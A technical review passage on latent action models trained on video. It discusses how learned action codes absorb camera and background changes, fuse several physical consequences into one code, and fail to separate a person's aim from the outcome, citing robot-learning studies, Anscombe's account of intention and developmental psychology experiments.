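Masks also remove some changes that the actor did cause. In the drawer clip, a mask on the hand excludes both the rattling cup and the sliding drawer from the loss. A mask on both hand and drawer would keep the drawer and exclude the cup, but whoever drew it would need to know already that the drawer mattered. Fechner and colleagues consider it impractical to list such objects in advance. They rely on the encoder to pick up whatever else in the frame helps to predict the actor's pixels. That might include the drawer, since the hand stops when the drawer does, but the code then describes the drawer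 only as far as it affects the hand.

### Optical flow

LAOF (2026) adds a loss term that trains the code to predict optical flow as well as the next frame. Flow leaves out colour, so it should mostly exclude a lamp's flicker. AMPLIFY (2025) uses a related signal, the paths of points tracked through the video.

The evidence for flow is mixed. In the table above, it barely helped on the moving bodies and hurt performance on the robot arm. Bu and colleagues found that it lowered robot success on all three of their benchmarks, from an average of 73.3% with plain LAPO to 69.1%. Codes made from flow alone did worst, at about 64%. This result is somewhat more credible because the researcher who led the study also led the work on LAOF. But the benchmarks have little background motion, so there may have been little for flow to remove. Lee and colleagues, however, found that predicting flow raised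 the normalised score from 0.05 to 0.18 on a simulated running cheetah with drifting colours and camera angle.

They also list flow as a typical target that is unaffected by the exogenous state. That seems too generous, because a passer-by produces flow and a swaying camera produces it across the whole frame. Flow is insensitive to changes in appearance, but it still includes movement the actor did not cause.

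### Two cameras on the same movement

Suppose a second camera films the kitchen from the side. The encoder can then take two frames from camera 2, while the decoder takes the earlier frame from camera 1 and has to predict camera 1's later frame. A code that describes how camera 2 shook doesn't help the decoder make that prediction.

Lee and colleagues analysed this kind of training in their linear model. Write *u* for the change in camera 1's view and *ũ* for the change in camera 2's. With the same assumptions as before, the loss reduces to

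$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|u - BD\tilde u\|^2\right].$$

In ordinary training, the code summarises the same change that the decoder has to reproduce. Here it summarises the change as seen by the other camera, so encoding a change helps the decoder only if it is correlated across the two views. Lee and colleagues assume that both changes are whitened, meaning rescaled so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. Under this assumption, the best code keeps the directions in which the two views correlate most strongly, a method called canonical correlation analysis.

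In the earlier example, a one-number code records the camera's sway (variance 4) and not the hand's movement (variance 1). If two cameras sway independently, training across views gives a code that records only the hand's movement, because camera 2's sway contains no information about camera 1's.

If the sway is replaced by a passer-by whom both cameras see, again with variance 4, the passer-by's movement and the hand's are both perfectly correlated across the views, so with whitening they tie. Without whitening, the general solution that Lee and colleagues derive again ranks the changes that both cameras see by size, so the passer-by comes first, with a strength of 2 against 1 for the hand.

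Their theory covers passers-by only if the exogenous state differs between the two versions, for instance because someone walks past in only one. Two cameras in one room differ mainly in viewpoint. MVP-LAM (2026), an earlier method from some of the same researchers, treats viewpoint as the exogenous state, and the paper reports that its codes carry more information about the true actions. This is a real improvement in handling camera motion, but the cup's rattle appears in both views, so training across views keeps it in the codes. The method also needs synchronised cameras, and the drawer clip, like most video of daily life, was filmed with only one.

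### Different features and cleaner footage

Predicting a pretrained vision network's features instead of pixels gives less weight to changes that barely affect those features. When Lee and colleagues trained a model on features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, the model attended more to the regions involved in manipulation, while a model trained on pixels often attended to the background.

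Bu and colleagues tried a simpler version that compresses the difference between the two frames' DINO features. It averaged 72.8% success, compared with 69.7% for pixel differences, and did better than pixel differences on all three benchmarks. Plain LAPO on raw frames still had the highest average, 73.3%, so good features weren't essential in those scenes. Bu and colleagues also tested CoMo, which is meant to prevent future leakage by giving the encoder feature differences instead of the later frame. It averaged 71.7%, slightly below LAPO on two benchmarks and four points below it on the third.

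Features can't be relied on to remove other people, whom a network trained to represent objects has every reason to represent.

In *FreshVLA*, Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) remove some changes the actor did not cause before training. They use only fixed third-person cameras, because the motion of a wrist camera is easy to confuse with the interaction. They also stabilise the video and discard frames where the background or lighting changes abruptly. To test the codes, they altered the images and measured how well a model trained on unaltered images could still read the robot's actions from them. Its error rose by about 2% with new backgrounds or lighting and about 7% with a new camera angle.

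These are good results, but Liang and colleagues did not train a version without the stabilising and discarding, so it is unclear how much those steps contributed. They did test another part of the method separately, which directs attention to image regions that change quickly. Adding it raised robot success on a benchmark of disturbed scenes from 74.8% to 80.4%. The gain was largest under sensor noise (62.0% to 84.4%), while success with rearranged objects fell from 82.4% to 76.3%. Speed is also an imperfect stand-in for cause, because a rattling cup changes faster than a drawer that someone closes gently.

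Requiring fixed cameras also excludes the drawer clip and all other head-camera video, and being able to use such video is much of the reason for learning codes without labels. The 227,894 recordings in Liang and colleagues' training set all show real or simulated robots.

### The remedies on the same model

These studies use different models and data, so their numbers are hard to compare. Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on the same model, starting with their grid world with the flickering bottom row. They trained one version on reconstruction alone, one with true actions for 1% of the data, and one that had to reconstruct across pairs of recordings with the same moves but different flicker.

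Without a remedy, the code had recorded the flicker. With either remedy, the decoder's error on the bottom row stayed high, so the code was not describing the flicker. The codes for a given move also stayed nearly the same at every brightness.

The consistency bound can't fully explain the result with labels, because the codes had 32 numbers and there were only four possible moves. A likelier reason is that the codebook had only five entries, which left little room for anything besides the moves. A model that gave every frame pair the same code would score perfectly on both measures, so the test shows that the remedies removed the flicker, but not that the codes kept the action.

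Their experiment on Bridge V2 measured both, using the probe for the arm's change in position and the robot-swap test. In the swap test, the output should resemble the true later frame.

| Training | Probe error | Output in the swap test |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction alone | 0.42 | Closer to the swapped frame by 0.69 dB |
| With reconstruction across exogenous states | 0.36 | Closer to the true frame by 3.18 dB |
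| On DINOv2 features | 0.32 | Closer to the true frame by 3.36 dB |
| With true actions | 0.12 | Closer to the true frame by 3.95 dB |

All three remedies largely stopped the robot's appearance from leaking through the code. Only training with true actions made the arm's movement much easier to read from the code, and part of that advantage is expected, because the probe measures what the extra loss term trains. Removing exogenous content evidently doesn't ensure that the code records the action instead.

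On the running cheetah, reconstruction across exogenous states, true actions and a jointly trained image encoder each raised the score from 0.05 to 0.15 or 0.16, close to the 0.18 for flow. The scores roughly tripled, but the policies were still poor.

### What the encoder never receives

Masks, flow, second views, pretrained features and cleaner footage all work on images. They can alter which visible changes the code keeps, but they can't add the hand's pressure on the drawer to it. A second camera behind the cabinet would film the falling glass, but training across views wouldn't teach the model to record it, because the glass doesn't help predict what the first camera sees.

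True action labels add information that the camera lacks, but only during training. Afterwards the encoder still receives just two frames, so a gentle push and a hard push that look identical get the same code, however many labels it trained on. Labels can still make the code follow the visible cues that accompany particular commands. For a robot arm closing the drawer, the command would typically specify how far the gripper should move, and would be the same whether or not the cup rattled.

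## How one code comes to carry several physical consequences

The push in the drawer clip has two visible consequences, the sliding drawer and the rattling cup, but most latent action models give the whole change a single code. If the cup rattles every time the drawer moves, that code can record both. If it rattles only sometimes, clips with and without the rattle may get the same codebook entry. If cups near moving drawers usually rattle, the decoder may draw the rattle even when the code contains nothing about the cup.

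### Effects that always occur together

Suppose a person shuts the drawer in half of the clips and opens it in the other half. The drawer moves by +3 or −3, in arbitrary units, and the cup shifts by +1 or −1 along with it. The covariance matrix has the two variances on its diagonal and the covariance in the other two places:

$$\Sigma = \begin{bmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 10 and 0, which are the variances along the principal directions, so a one-number code reaches zero loss in the linear model of Zhang and colleagues. The code records how far each change goes along a direction in which the drawer moves three times as far as the cup, and the decoder recovers both movements from that number.

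If the cup instead shifts independently of the drawer, the off-diagonal entries are zero and the eigenvalues are 9 and 1. The best one-number code then records the drawer's movement and omits the cup's, for a loss of 1. The cup moves just as much in both cases, so the first code includes its movement only because it always accompanies the drawer's larger movement.

The first code can't represent one movement without the other, though. If, after training, someone holds the cup still while the drawer shuts, the true change is (3, 0), but the model reconstructs it as (2.7, 0.9), with the cup moving almost as far as usual. If someone bumps the counter and only the cup moves, the true change is (0, 1), but the reconstruction is (0.3, 0.1), in which the cup hardly moves and the drawer shifts slightly although nobody touched it.

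On the original footage, a linear probe would decode the cup's movement from this code perfectly, but that wouldn't show that the code represents the movement as a separate event.

A longer code doesn't help either, because the second direction has no variance in the training footage and a second number would have nothing to record. The model needs clips in which one movement occurs without the other. If the cup stays still in one clip out of ten, the eigenvalues become about 9.82 and 0.08, and a two-number code can distinguish the two cases. But the new direction holds less than 1% of the variance, so if the footage also contains other changes, a short code would probably leave it out.

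Some visible changes that accompany an action are harder to notice than a rattle. *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* points out that a moving arm uncovers parts of the scene it had been hiding, as a hand does when it leaves the drawer. The decoder's other inputs don't show what was behind the hand, so a code that helps it draw the uncovered patch has to carry some of that content, which differs from kitchen to kitchen.

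Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing fusion directly, in *Factored Latent Action World Models*. Their model divides a scene into a fixed number of factors, each with its own code. They trained it on a simulated grid world with four agents, two of which always made the same move at the same time, wherever they stood. With only three factors, some agents had to share one, and the model consistently grouped the two that moved together. The result therefore shows which agents fuse first, but not whether they would still fuse if each could have its own factor.

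### Different changes under one codebook entry

A codebook can merge changes even when they occur separately. Suppose the cup shifts independently of the drawer, giving four equally common kinds of clip: (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). With two codebook entries, squared error is lowest when one entry is used for shutting and the other for opening. Each entry then covers both directions of the cup's shift, so the decoder minimizes error by outputting their average, a cup that hasn't moved.

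Four entries would remove the error, but the number of entries needed multiplies with every independent thing in the scene. Wang and colleagues use the example of an intersection with three road users. If each can do eight different things, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations.

Real codebooks can be much smaller than that. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which learns playable game-like worlds from video, used eight entries. That is a reasonable number of buttons for a player, but the entries also have to cover whatever else changes on the screen. LAPA has 4,096 codes, each a sequence of four entries. In principle each position could describe a different object, but nothing in the training reserves a position for the cup.

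Garrido and colleagues tried codebooks with 16, 1,024, 4,096 and 32,768 entries on YouTube video. In the clip of the man walking into the room, even the best codebook version produced something closer to a blob, while the continuous codes reproduced his movement. We would expect a blob if one codebook entry covered many different ways of walking in and the decoder drew a compromise between them, but Garrido and colleagues didn't test this explanation. In clips of people handling objects, the codebook codes kept the rough motion but captured finer detail, such as an object turning, less well.

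A larger codebook might not fix this. Garrido and colleagues stopped enlarging theirs when the model began to leave some entries unused, so adding entries no longer increased its capacity.

Merging does less harm where there are few distinct actions. Garrido and colleagues found that codebook codes worked well on footage of a robot arm and of a robot driving around, and attributed this to the simplicity of the actions. In Wang and colleagues' grid world, a codebook model in the style of *Genie* beat one with a continuous code, with a PSNR of 33.9 dB against 24.0 dB. Both models used a single code for the whole scene. On real driving video, the continuous model did better, with 18.1 dB against 16.0 dB. A codebook probably suits the grid world better than traffic because agents in a grid have only a few moves.

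### The decoder fills in the consequence

The same code can also have different results in different scenes, because the decoder combines it with the earlier frame. *OneLA* (2026), a single world model for driving, robotics, games and navigation, relies on this. It uses the same codes for all four kinds of video, so it has to infer each code's result from the image.

Garrido and colleagues tested this by inferring codes from one video and giving them to the decoder with frames from another. In one test, the codes came from a man moving left and the frames showed a ball in flight. The ball moved left instead of continuing on its path. With a very tight limit on the code, the ball stayed on its original path. Looser limits slowed it more and more, until it followed the man's motion completely.

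These codes seem to specify where motion occurs in the picture, but evidently not that a man is walking. When Garrido and colleagues applied codes from a walking man to a video of two people, only the person closest to the walker's position in the picture began to move. In another example, a person standing still started walking only once the transferred motion reached their position.

Garrido and colleagues call such codes camera-relative. Such a code means roughly "whatever is here in the picture moves left", with both the place and the direction measured from the camera. They attribute this to the variety of the footage, because YouTube videos show many kinds of bodies and objects and have only the camera in common.

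For the drawer clip, the code might record that the thing at the bottom of the picture slides away. The same code, applied to a different kitchen, could push in a dishwasher rack. If the person looked slightly to one side while pushing the same drawer in the same way, the push would get a different code.

The same problem comes up when researchers translate robot commands into codes. Garrido and colleagues trained one translator that received only the command, and the predicted robot arm stayed still whatever the command was. The right code depended on where the camera and the arm were, which wasn't in the translator's input. With a translator that also received the previous frame, the predicted arm moved properly.

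The decoder's output also depends on its training data. When Garrido and colleagues trained a model only on recordings of robot arms and then gave it a clip of a person entering a room, it drew a robot arm entering instead.

In other transfers, the number of people or their movements changed:

- Two people each raised their right arm in the source video. Applied to a video of one person, the codes made that person raise both arms.
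- Someone entered an empty room in the source video. In a room that already had a person in it, tightly limited codes made both the newcomer and that person move. With looser limits, the person who was already there either moved along with the newcomer once they overlapped, or disappeared.
- If the source video also contained a person standing still, the person in the second room stood still too.

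The last result suggests that these codes carry some information about the other person staying put, as well as about the newcomer. Garrido and colleagues interpret this result as a sign that the model can tell people from background.

Garrido and colleagues tested transfer on a larger scale with a round trip. They inferred codes from video A, applied them to a random video B, inferred codes again from the resulting prediction, and applied those to video A. If the codes transfer well, the prediction for A should be almost as good as with the original codes. The table gives the prediction error over two seconds, measured in LPIPS (lower is better), for videos of human activities (Kinetics) and recordings from a moving robot (RECON).

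| Limit on the code | Capacity | Kinetics, original codes | Kinetics, after round trip | RECON, original codes | RECON, after round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Low | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Sparsity | High | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Added noise | Low | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Added noise | High | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Codebook | Low | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
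| Codebook | High | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The error rises by between 3% and 34%. The codebook versions have the smallest increases, but that isn't much of an achievement. A decoder that ignored its codes would show no increase at all, and the codebook versions are the closest to that. The high-capacity sparse and noisy codes lose more on the trip and still end up with lower errors. (Very loose limits can have a cost too. In one example, only the movement of the man's upper body came back.)

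Garrido and colleagues point out that transfer between random videos isn't well defined, so the absolute gaps are hard to interpret. The test also doesn't check what happened in video B. Codes inferred from the man moved the ball, and codes inferred from the ball then moved the man again. The test counts this as a success, although a walking man and a sliding ball share little physically beyond their direction of travel.

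Jiang, Gu and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Olaf-World* (2026), where they write that learned codes often fail to transfer because they mix in details of the scene and have no shared coordinate system. They trace this to a loss that applies only within each clip, so nothing makes a code mean the same thing in another clip. The codes may therefore carry over as movements on the screen but not as actions, which would be compatible with what Garrido and colleagues found. Jiang and colleagues propose aligning codes across clips by the visible effects of the actions. This should make the codes more consistent, but it would not separate two different actions with the same visible effect.

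It is therefore hard to tell from a predicted video whether the code contains information about the cup. If cups near closing drawers nearly always rattled in the training footage, the decoder could predict the rattle from an image of the cup and a code for the drawer's movement. Replacing that code with one for "no movement" would then remove both the drawer's movement and the rattle, even though the original code contained nothing about the cup.

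### A separate code for each moving thing

Several recent models use more than one code per frame pair. In Wang and colleagues' model, a number of slots compete for regions of the image, and each slot also draws on its own past so that it stays with the same thing. Write $s_1, \dots, s_K$ for the slots of the earlier frame and $s'_i$ for slot *i* of the later one. Each slot then gets its own code and its own prediction:

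$$z_i = \psi_{\text{IDM}}(s_1, \dots, s_K, s'_i), \qquad \hat{s}'_i = \psi_{\text{FDM}}(s_1, \dots, s_K, z_i).$$

All the slots share one encoder and one decoder, so the model has to learn what a single road user can do rather than every combination of what three can do.

When four agents in the grid world moved independently, the model mostly encoded them in separate factors. Wang and colleagues measured how far each factor described only one agent, and how far each agent's information was confined to one factor. Both scores were 0.91, compared with about 0.3 for random representations. Using only two factors for the four agents lowered prediction quality, but using 8 or 16 did no harm, and each agent still had its own factor. Users could also change one agent's code without changing the others'.

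The model predicted some games better than a world model that had the player's true actions. In Starpilot, a space shooter, it reached 29.3 dB, compared with 25.8 dB for the other model. Wang and colleagues explain that the true actions covered only the player, while the inferred codes also captured the enemies' movements. This helps prediction, but it also makes an enemy's code as much a "latent action" as the player's. Identifying the player's code requires labels or a person's judgement.

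Daniel, Qi and colleagues (2026) go further in *Latent Particle World Models* and represent the scene as many small particles, each with a position, a size, an appearance and a code of seven numbers. They argue that a single code for the whole frame cannot naturally disentangle local events, such as "secondary contact events in robotics". The rattling cup is a good example. Their argument seems a little too strong, since a long enough single code can hold two independent movements. The particles add a fixed assignment of each code to a place in the picture.

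In tests by Daniel and colleagues, the method predicted video of a robot gripper better than a similar model that divides the image into fixed patches, with an LPIPS error of 0.070 compared with 0.113. On another robot dataset the two were nearly level (0.062 and 0.063). They also report that performance depended on having a code for each particle instead of one for the frame. But these measures score the whole picture, so a small secondary contact barely affects them. The method also needs footage with little camera motion, which rules out the drawer clip.

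Separate codes aren't enough if they don't stay attached to the same objects. *PlaySlot* (2025) also divides scenes into slots. Daniel and colleagues describe it as having one global code, which they say is partly why its objects drift. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, however, *PlaySlot* had a code for every slot. It matched their model in the grid world but scored 18.3 dB in Starpilot, against 29.3 for theirs. They attribute the gap to slots that didn't stay with the same object.

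### Moving objects or consequences?

None of these tests measures whether a model can separate an action from its side effects. The agents in the grid world choose their own moves, but a cup does not, and the structure of Wang and colleagues' model makes this a problem. The model predicts the cup's slot from the earlier state of every slot and the cup's own code, but not the drawer's code. If the drawer starts to move and the cup starts to rattle in the same step, the cup's code has to record the rattle, as if the cup had acted by itself. A user who set the drawer's code to "shut" and left the cup's code at "still" would probably see the drawer close next to a motionless cup, at least for that step.

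Wang and colleagues did want the model to handle interactions, such as a passenger moving because the car moves. Letting each prediction see all the earlier slots should help once the car is moving. They also tried a version in which every prediction had access to all the codes, so the drawer's code could have affected the prediction for the cup. That version predicted about equally well but tended to fuse several entities into one factor again, because nothing encouraged it to keep them separate.

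The particles in Daniel and colleagues' model can exchange information while the model predicts the next step, so a drawer's code could affect what it predicts for a cup. But the model also infers the codes from all the particles together, so information about the drawer can enter the cup's code. To control a robot, Daniel and colleagues train another network on labelled recordings to combine all the particles' codes into one command. When a robot arm had to push cubes, this approach did about as well as the best comparison method with one cube and worse than it on the harder tasks.

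*Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) uses labels earlier. It tests how well a linear model can predict the true action from each slot, then learns codes from the slots that do best. This should discard a video playing in the background. It might not discard the cup, because a side effect that happens with every push correlates with the action just as the intended effect does.

*Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) questions whether objects are the right unit, since a change can happen within an object, across several, or without regard to their boundaries. Its model divides the change between two frames into patches and assigns each patch the nearest entry from a shared codebook of local changes, such as a shifting edge or a surface that deforms on contact. In the drawer clip, the edge of the drawer and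 the edge of the cup would fall into different patches, so the model could record both movements without identifying either object. The two patches might well get the same entry, each at its own location.

This vocabulary carried over fairly well to a new body. Nam and colleagues trained it on a simulated walker and applied it unchanged to a running cheetah. Reconstruction error rose by 49%, compared with 65% for a model with one code per frame pair. With an input that emphasises changes in motion, the increases were 20% and 58%. For control, they then combined the local entries into a single code of 256 numbers. These codes were slightly harder to predict from the current frame than LAPO codes of the same length, but much easier to translate into true actions.

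However, the combining step merges the separate changes again. The first step is also difficult, because small patches show too little of a movement, while large ones can mix movements from several sources. Nam and colleagues don't claim that an entry corresponds to one true action or one physical cause. They also argue that, in general, no method can recover causes from frames alone, because different physical changes can produce the same picture, and different combinations of the actor's action and outside influences can produce the same physical change. Even with separate codes for the drawer and the cup, a model couldn't determine from identical frames whether the drawer had shaken the cup or the person's elbow had knocked the counter out of view.

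## Why the code does not separate what was meant from what happened

Two people can produce the same pair of frames while trying to do different things, and a clumsy person can produce frames that show the opposite of what they intended. The code therefore indicates what a person meant only to the extent that outcomes usually match aims.

### One movement, many descriptions

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagined a man pumping water into a house's drinking-water tank. Someone else has poisoned the source and told him so. The people in the house are leaders of a murderous state, and the poisoner hopes that better people will replace them. As the man pumps, his muscles contract, his arm casts a shadow on a rockery, and the pump clicks in a noticeable rhythm. From one spot, the shadow looks like a face.

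The man is pumping water, poisoning a household, casting a shadow and beating out a rhythm. All these descriptions are true, and for Anscombe they describe one action. To find out whether it is intentional under a given description, she asks "Why are you doing that?", in the sense that calls for a reason. If the man answers that he wasn't aware he was doing it, the question doesn't apply. *Anscombe's Intention*, on the teaching site God and the Good Life, explains that the man has a reason for poisoning the household but didn't realise he was tapping out a rhythm, so the action is intentional under the first description but not the second. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* points out that the answer to one "Why?" is often a further description of the same action. The man moves his arm because he is pumping, and he pumps because he is refilling the supply.

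A latent action model trained on film of this man would record his arm and the handle, and quite possibly his shadow if it covers enough of the picture. It would have no access to the clicks or the poison. If a second man who knew nothing about the poison made exactly the same strokes, the model would assign them the same codes.

The push in the drawer clip also has several true descriptions, including "shutting the drawer", "rattling the cup" and "knocking a glass down behind the cabinet". The person could give a reason for the first and would probably be surprised by the last. Anscombe adds a condition for doing one thing in order to achieve another. Someone can't be pushing gently in order to let a neighbour sleep while accepting that a gentle push will wake the neighbour anyway. This condition concerns what the person accepts, which needn't affect how the hand moves.

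Philosophers disagree about whether an intention is a mental state, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as one of the deep divisions between theories. On either view, the code is missing information about the intention. If an intention is a mental state, the camera doesn't record it. If it is a matter of how a movement fits the person's reasons and the rest of what they are doing, most of it lies outside any two frames.

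### The same frames with different aims

Suppose the first frame shows a hand holding a cup just above the counter, and the second shows the cup upright on the counter with the hand open above it. The person may have put the cup down or let it slip. Call the person's aim *g*. The code is computed from the two frames, so it can't tell us more about the aim than the frames do:

$$I(z; g) \le I\big((o, o'); g\big),$$

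where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

If 95 of every 100 such pairs in the footage come from someone putting the cup down and the other five from slips, the best guess from the code is always "put down". A probe that always made this guess would be 95% accurate, even though it would get every slip wrong. Its accuracy would come from how rarely people drop cups, so it would not be evidence that the code records aims.

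In an example from Anscombe, someone asks why you knocked a cup off the table, and you answer that you thought you saw a face at the window and it made you jump. That answer gives a cause of the movement, whereas someone who swept the cup off in anger would have a reason. The arm and the cup could look the same in both cases, at least in two frames.

When an attempt fails, a code that records the failure gets a lower loss than one that records the aim. Suppose a person reaches to shut the drawer, but their hand slides off the front and the drawer doesn't move. On the scale used earlier, shutting it would have moved it by 3 units. A code that makes the decoder draw a shut drawer therefore has a squared error of 9 for the drawer, while a code for "the hand slipped and the drawer stayed still" has an error of zero. Training pushes the encoder towards the second code, and a policy that imitates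 the clip learns to predict a slip. A large code could also hold the aim in a number that the decoder ignores, but this would not reduce the error, and it would increase the penalty if the bottleneck were noise or sparsity.

### How toddlers respond to failed attempts

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested whether 18-month-olds copy what an adult does or what the adult is trying to do. The 40 toddlers were too young to explain their reasoning, so he looked at what they did with the adult's objects afterwards.

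Meltzoff used five specially made objects, each with a target act: pulling a dumbbell apart, pressing a recessed button with a stick, hanging a loop on a prong, dropping beads into a cylinder, and fitting a square with a hole over a peg. He put ten toddlers in each of four groups. The first group saw an adult perform each act three times. The second saw three failed attempts at each act. For example, the stick came down to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. The adult gave no sign of failure in words or facial expression. The third group saw the adult handle the objects without attempting the acts, and the fourth saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

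| What the toddlers saw | Target acts produced, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The completed act | 38 |
| Failed attempts only | 40 |
| Handling without any attempt | 10 |
| No demonstration | 12 |

The toddlers who had seen only failures did as well as those who had seen the completed acts. They took 5.1 seconds on average to complete the act, compared with 4.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. They didn't seem to find the act by trial and error. Toddlers could also copy surface movements, since nine of the ten in the handling group reproduced at least one of the adult's arbitrary movements.

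In a second experiment, 60 other toddlers saw a failed attempt to pull the dumbbell apart. Half saw a person's fingers slip off the ends, and half saw mechanical pincers make closely matched movements and slip off in the same way. Both groups watched attentively, but 60% of those who saw the person then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who saw the machine. Meltzoff concludes that the toddlers understood people, but not devices, in terms of goals. The device only roughly imitated a hand, so other differences may account for part of the gap, but the path of the movement was clearly not enough to produce the higher rate.

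A latent action model would give each of the three missed presses a code for that particular miss. The misses fall on different sides of the button, so someone who compares them can work out what the adult was aiming at, but an encoder that receives two frames from one attempt cannot make that comparison. The toddlers also had a year and a half of experience with people. A policy built on a large vision-language model might make a similar inference, but it would have to infer the aim from its own knowledge, since the codes describe only the misses.

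Even the toddlers inferred only the aim that such movements usually have, not the adult's real intention. As Meltzoff notes, the adult was acting and intended to look as though he were trying. Probably no one could have inferred more from the demonstration.

### Can software recognise an accident?

Video does contain clues that something has gone wrong, and models can learn some of them. For *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019) collected 20,338 clips, totaling more than 50 hours, from "fail" compilations on YouTube. They used these compilations because ordinary video datasets usually show competent people and so contain few failures to learn from. Paid annotators marked the moment when the action started to become unintentional, and usually agreed to within about half a second.

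The researchers then trained networks to classify one-second clips as intentional, unintentional or in transition, to find the moment of transition, and to predict a failure 1.5 seconds ahead. Their best network was first trained to recognise activities in more than 600,000 labelled videos. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes, for comparison, a simple model that uses only the amount of motion.

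| Task | Best network | Amount of motion | Chance | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a one-second stretch | 64.0 | 44.0 | 33.3 | Not measured |
| Find the transition, within 1 second | 75.9 | 50.7 | 25.9 | 88.0 |
| Find the transition, within 0.25 seconds | 46.7 | 23.1 | 6.8 | 62.1 |
| Predict a failure 1.5 seconds ahead | 59.7 | Not measured | 50.0 | Not measured |

Always choosing the middle of the clip gives 53.1%, so the 75.9% is less impressive than it looks, but the network clearly learned more than the amount of movement.

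Features learned without labels provide the best evidence against a strong version of this section's argument. Epstein and colleagues trained a network to tell how much a video had been sped up or slowed down, then froze it and fitted a linear classifier to its features. The classifier sorted 53.4% of the one-second clips correctly, almost the same as the 53.6% for frozen features learned from activity labels. Speed is a sensible clue to intent, since someone who sits down slowly probably meant to, while someone who drops suddenly into a chair may have fallen. A latent action code that records fast motion might therefore also contain a weak signal that something was an accident.

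But the network used 16 frames instead of two, and people had to supply the labels that linked its features to intention. It also performed poorly when the cause was hard to see or required background knowledge, as with ice on the ground, an obstructed view or not knowing that fire is hot. The labels mark when an action stops going as intended, but not what the person was trying to do. A model could learn that a tumbling body means failure without learning whether the person was trying to jump or climb.

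Later work requires fuller explanations from models. *Navigating Hallucinations for Reasoning of Unintentional Activities* (2024) uses the Oops! clips and crime footage to test how well video-language models reason about unintentional events, with multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions. In *EgoOops* (2024), the model gets head-camera video of people following written procedures, along with the text, and has to find their mistakes. The model doesn't have to guess what the people were supposed to do, but the multimodal language models tested still had limited ability to judge whether an action corrected an earlier mistake.

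These studies test systems designed or prompted to recognise accidents and mistakes. They show that longer stretches of video can contain evidence about intention, but they don't test whether latent action codes preserve that evidence.

### What skilled behaviour leaves for the code

An action that goes exactly as planned can also be partly missing from the code. The linear analysis described earlier left out the fact that skilled people act on what they see. Zhang and colleagues therefore also consider an actor whose action *a* has a predictable part and a random part:

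$$a = \Pi_d\, o + \pi_s.$$

Here $\Pi_d$ is a table of weights that turns the first frame into the predictable part of the action, and $\pi_s$ is the part that the frame doesn't determine. The action changes the picture by *q* = *Xa*, where *X* is another fixed table of weights. The decoder already has *o*, so it can learn to work out the predictable change, $X\Pi_d\, o$, without the code. If we put this policy into the earlier expression for the error and choose the best *A*, the loss becomes

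$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|(I - BD)(X\pi_s + \epsilon)\|_2^2\right].$$

The predictable part of the action has dropped out. Only the random part still competes with exogenous change for room in the code.

Suppose the hand's movement has variance 4 and the camera's sway has variance 1, the reverse of the earlier example. A code with one number would normally record the hand. But if the first frame predicts 90% of the variance in the hand's movement and none of the sway, the hand's remaining variance is only 0.4, compared with 1 for the sway. The best code now records the sway, although the hand moves as much as before.

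To test the effect, Zhang and colleagues simulated actions of the form

$$a = \chi\,\Pi_d\, o + (1-\chi)\,\pi_s$$

and varied χ, which sets how predictable the actor is. The more predictable the actor, the less the code revealed about the action. If χ is 1, the first frame determines the action completely, and the code is needed only for exogenous change. They suggest that expert recordings may not be enough and that footage of more exploratory behaviour could help.

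We infer from this that the outcome a person was aiming for may be the part of the change most likely to be missing from the code, though their simulation did not measure this. In video of skilled people, the intended part of an action is often the predictable part. When a hand rests on the front of a half-open drawer, it is fairly obvious that the drawer is about to shut. The exact speed of the push, the tilt of the head and the rattle of the cup are harder to predict, so the decoder needs the code to supply them.

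The code can still carry some of what a person intended, because many aims are not predictable from the first frame. If the kitchen has three open drawers and the person shuts the middle one, the choice of drawer is intended, and the code has to supply it. The loss also doesn't penalise a code for including what the first frame already predicts, though it doesn't reward this either.

Training results suggest that real codes also include much of what the current frame can predict. If they contained only what the frame can't predict, training a policy to predict them from that frame would fail, because the policy could do no better than output an average. Schmidt and Jiang's policies did learn useful behaviour from expert play, so the codes in deep models probably lose only some of the predictable actions. A robot policy that also receives an instruction, such as "shut the middle drawer", has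 the further advantage of information that the decoder couldn't get from the picture.

The predictable part could make a world model hard to control even if the pictures look right. If the decoder has learned that a drawer shuts after a hand is placed on it, it may draw the drawer shutting whatever code the user supplies. The prediction would match most of the training footage, but the user would have no code for leaving the drawer open.

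### Competence, context and language

Most people succeed at most simple tasks, so for robot training, a code for "the drawer shut" can serve as a label for what the person was trying to do. This helps explain why latent action codes work. But the label is unreliable in footage of failures, where what happened differs from what the person intended.

Researchers can make aim and outcome match more closely by removing failures from the data. *UniVLA* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, following an earlier procedure that drops failed demonstrations from the data used to adapt the policy. Someone has therefore already picked out the recordings that achieved their aim, either by judgment or with a test of success. This filtering is sensible when teaching a robot, but good results on such data can't show that the codes distinguish an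 aim from an accident.

A longer window gives the encoder more evidence. In *ViPRA* (Routray, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the encoder processes a whole short clip before it outputs the code for each step, so each code can draw on later frames. The researchers say this makes a code sensitive to "local motion intent", and give the example of telling a pickup from a putdown by the surrounding frames. In the cup example, later frames might show the person calmly reaching for a plate or lunging to catch something. Either would be good evidence of whether the cup had slipped.

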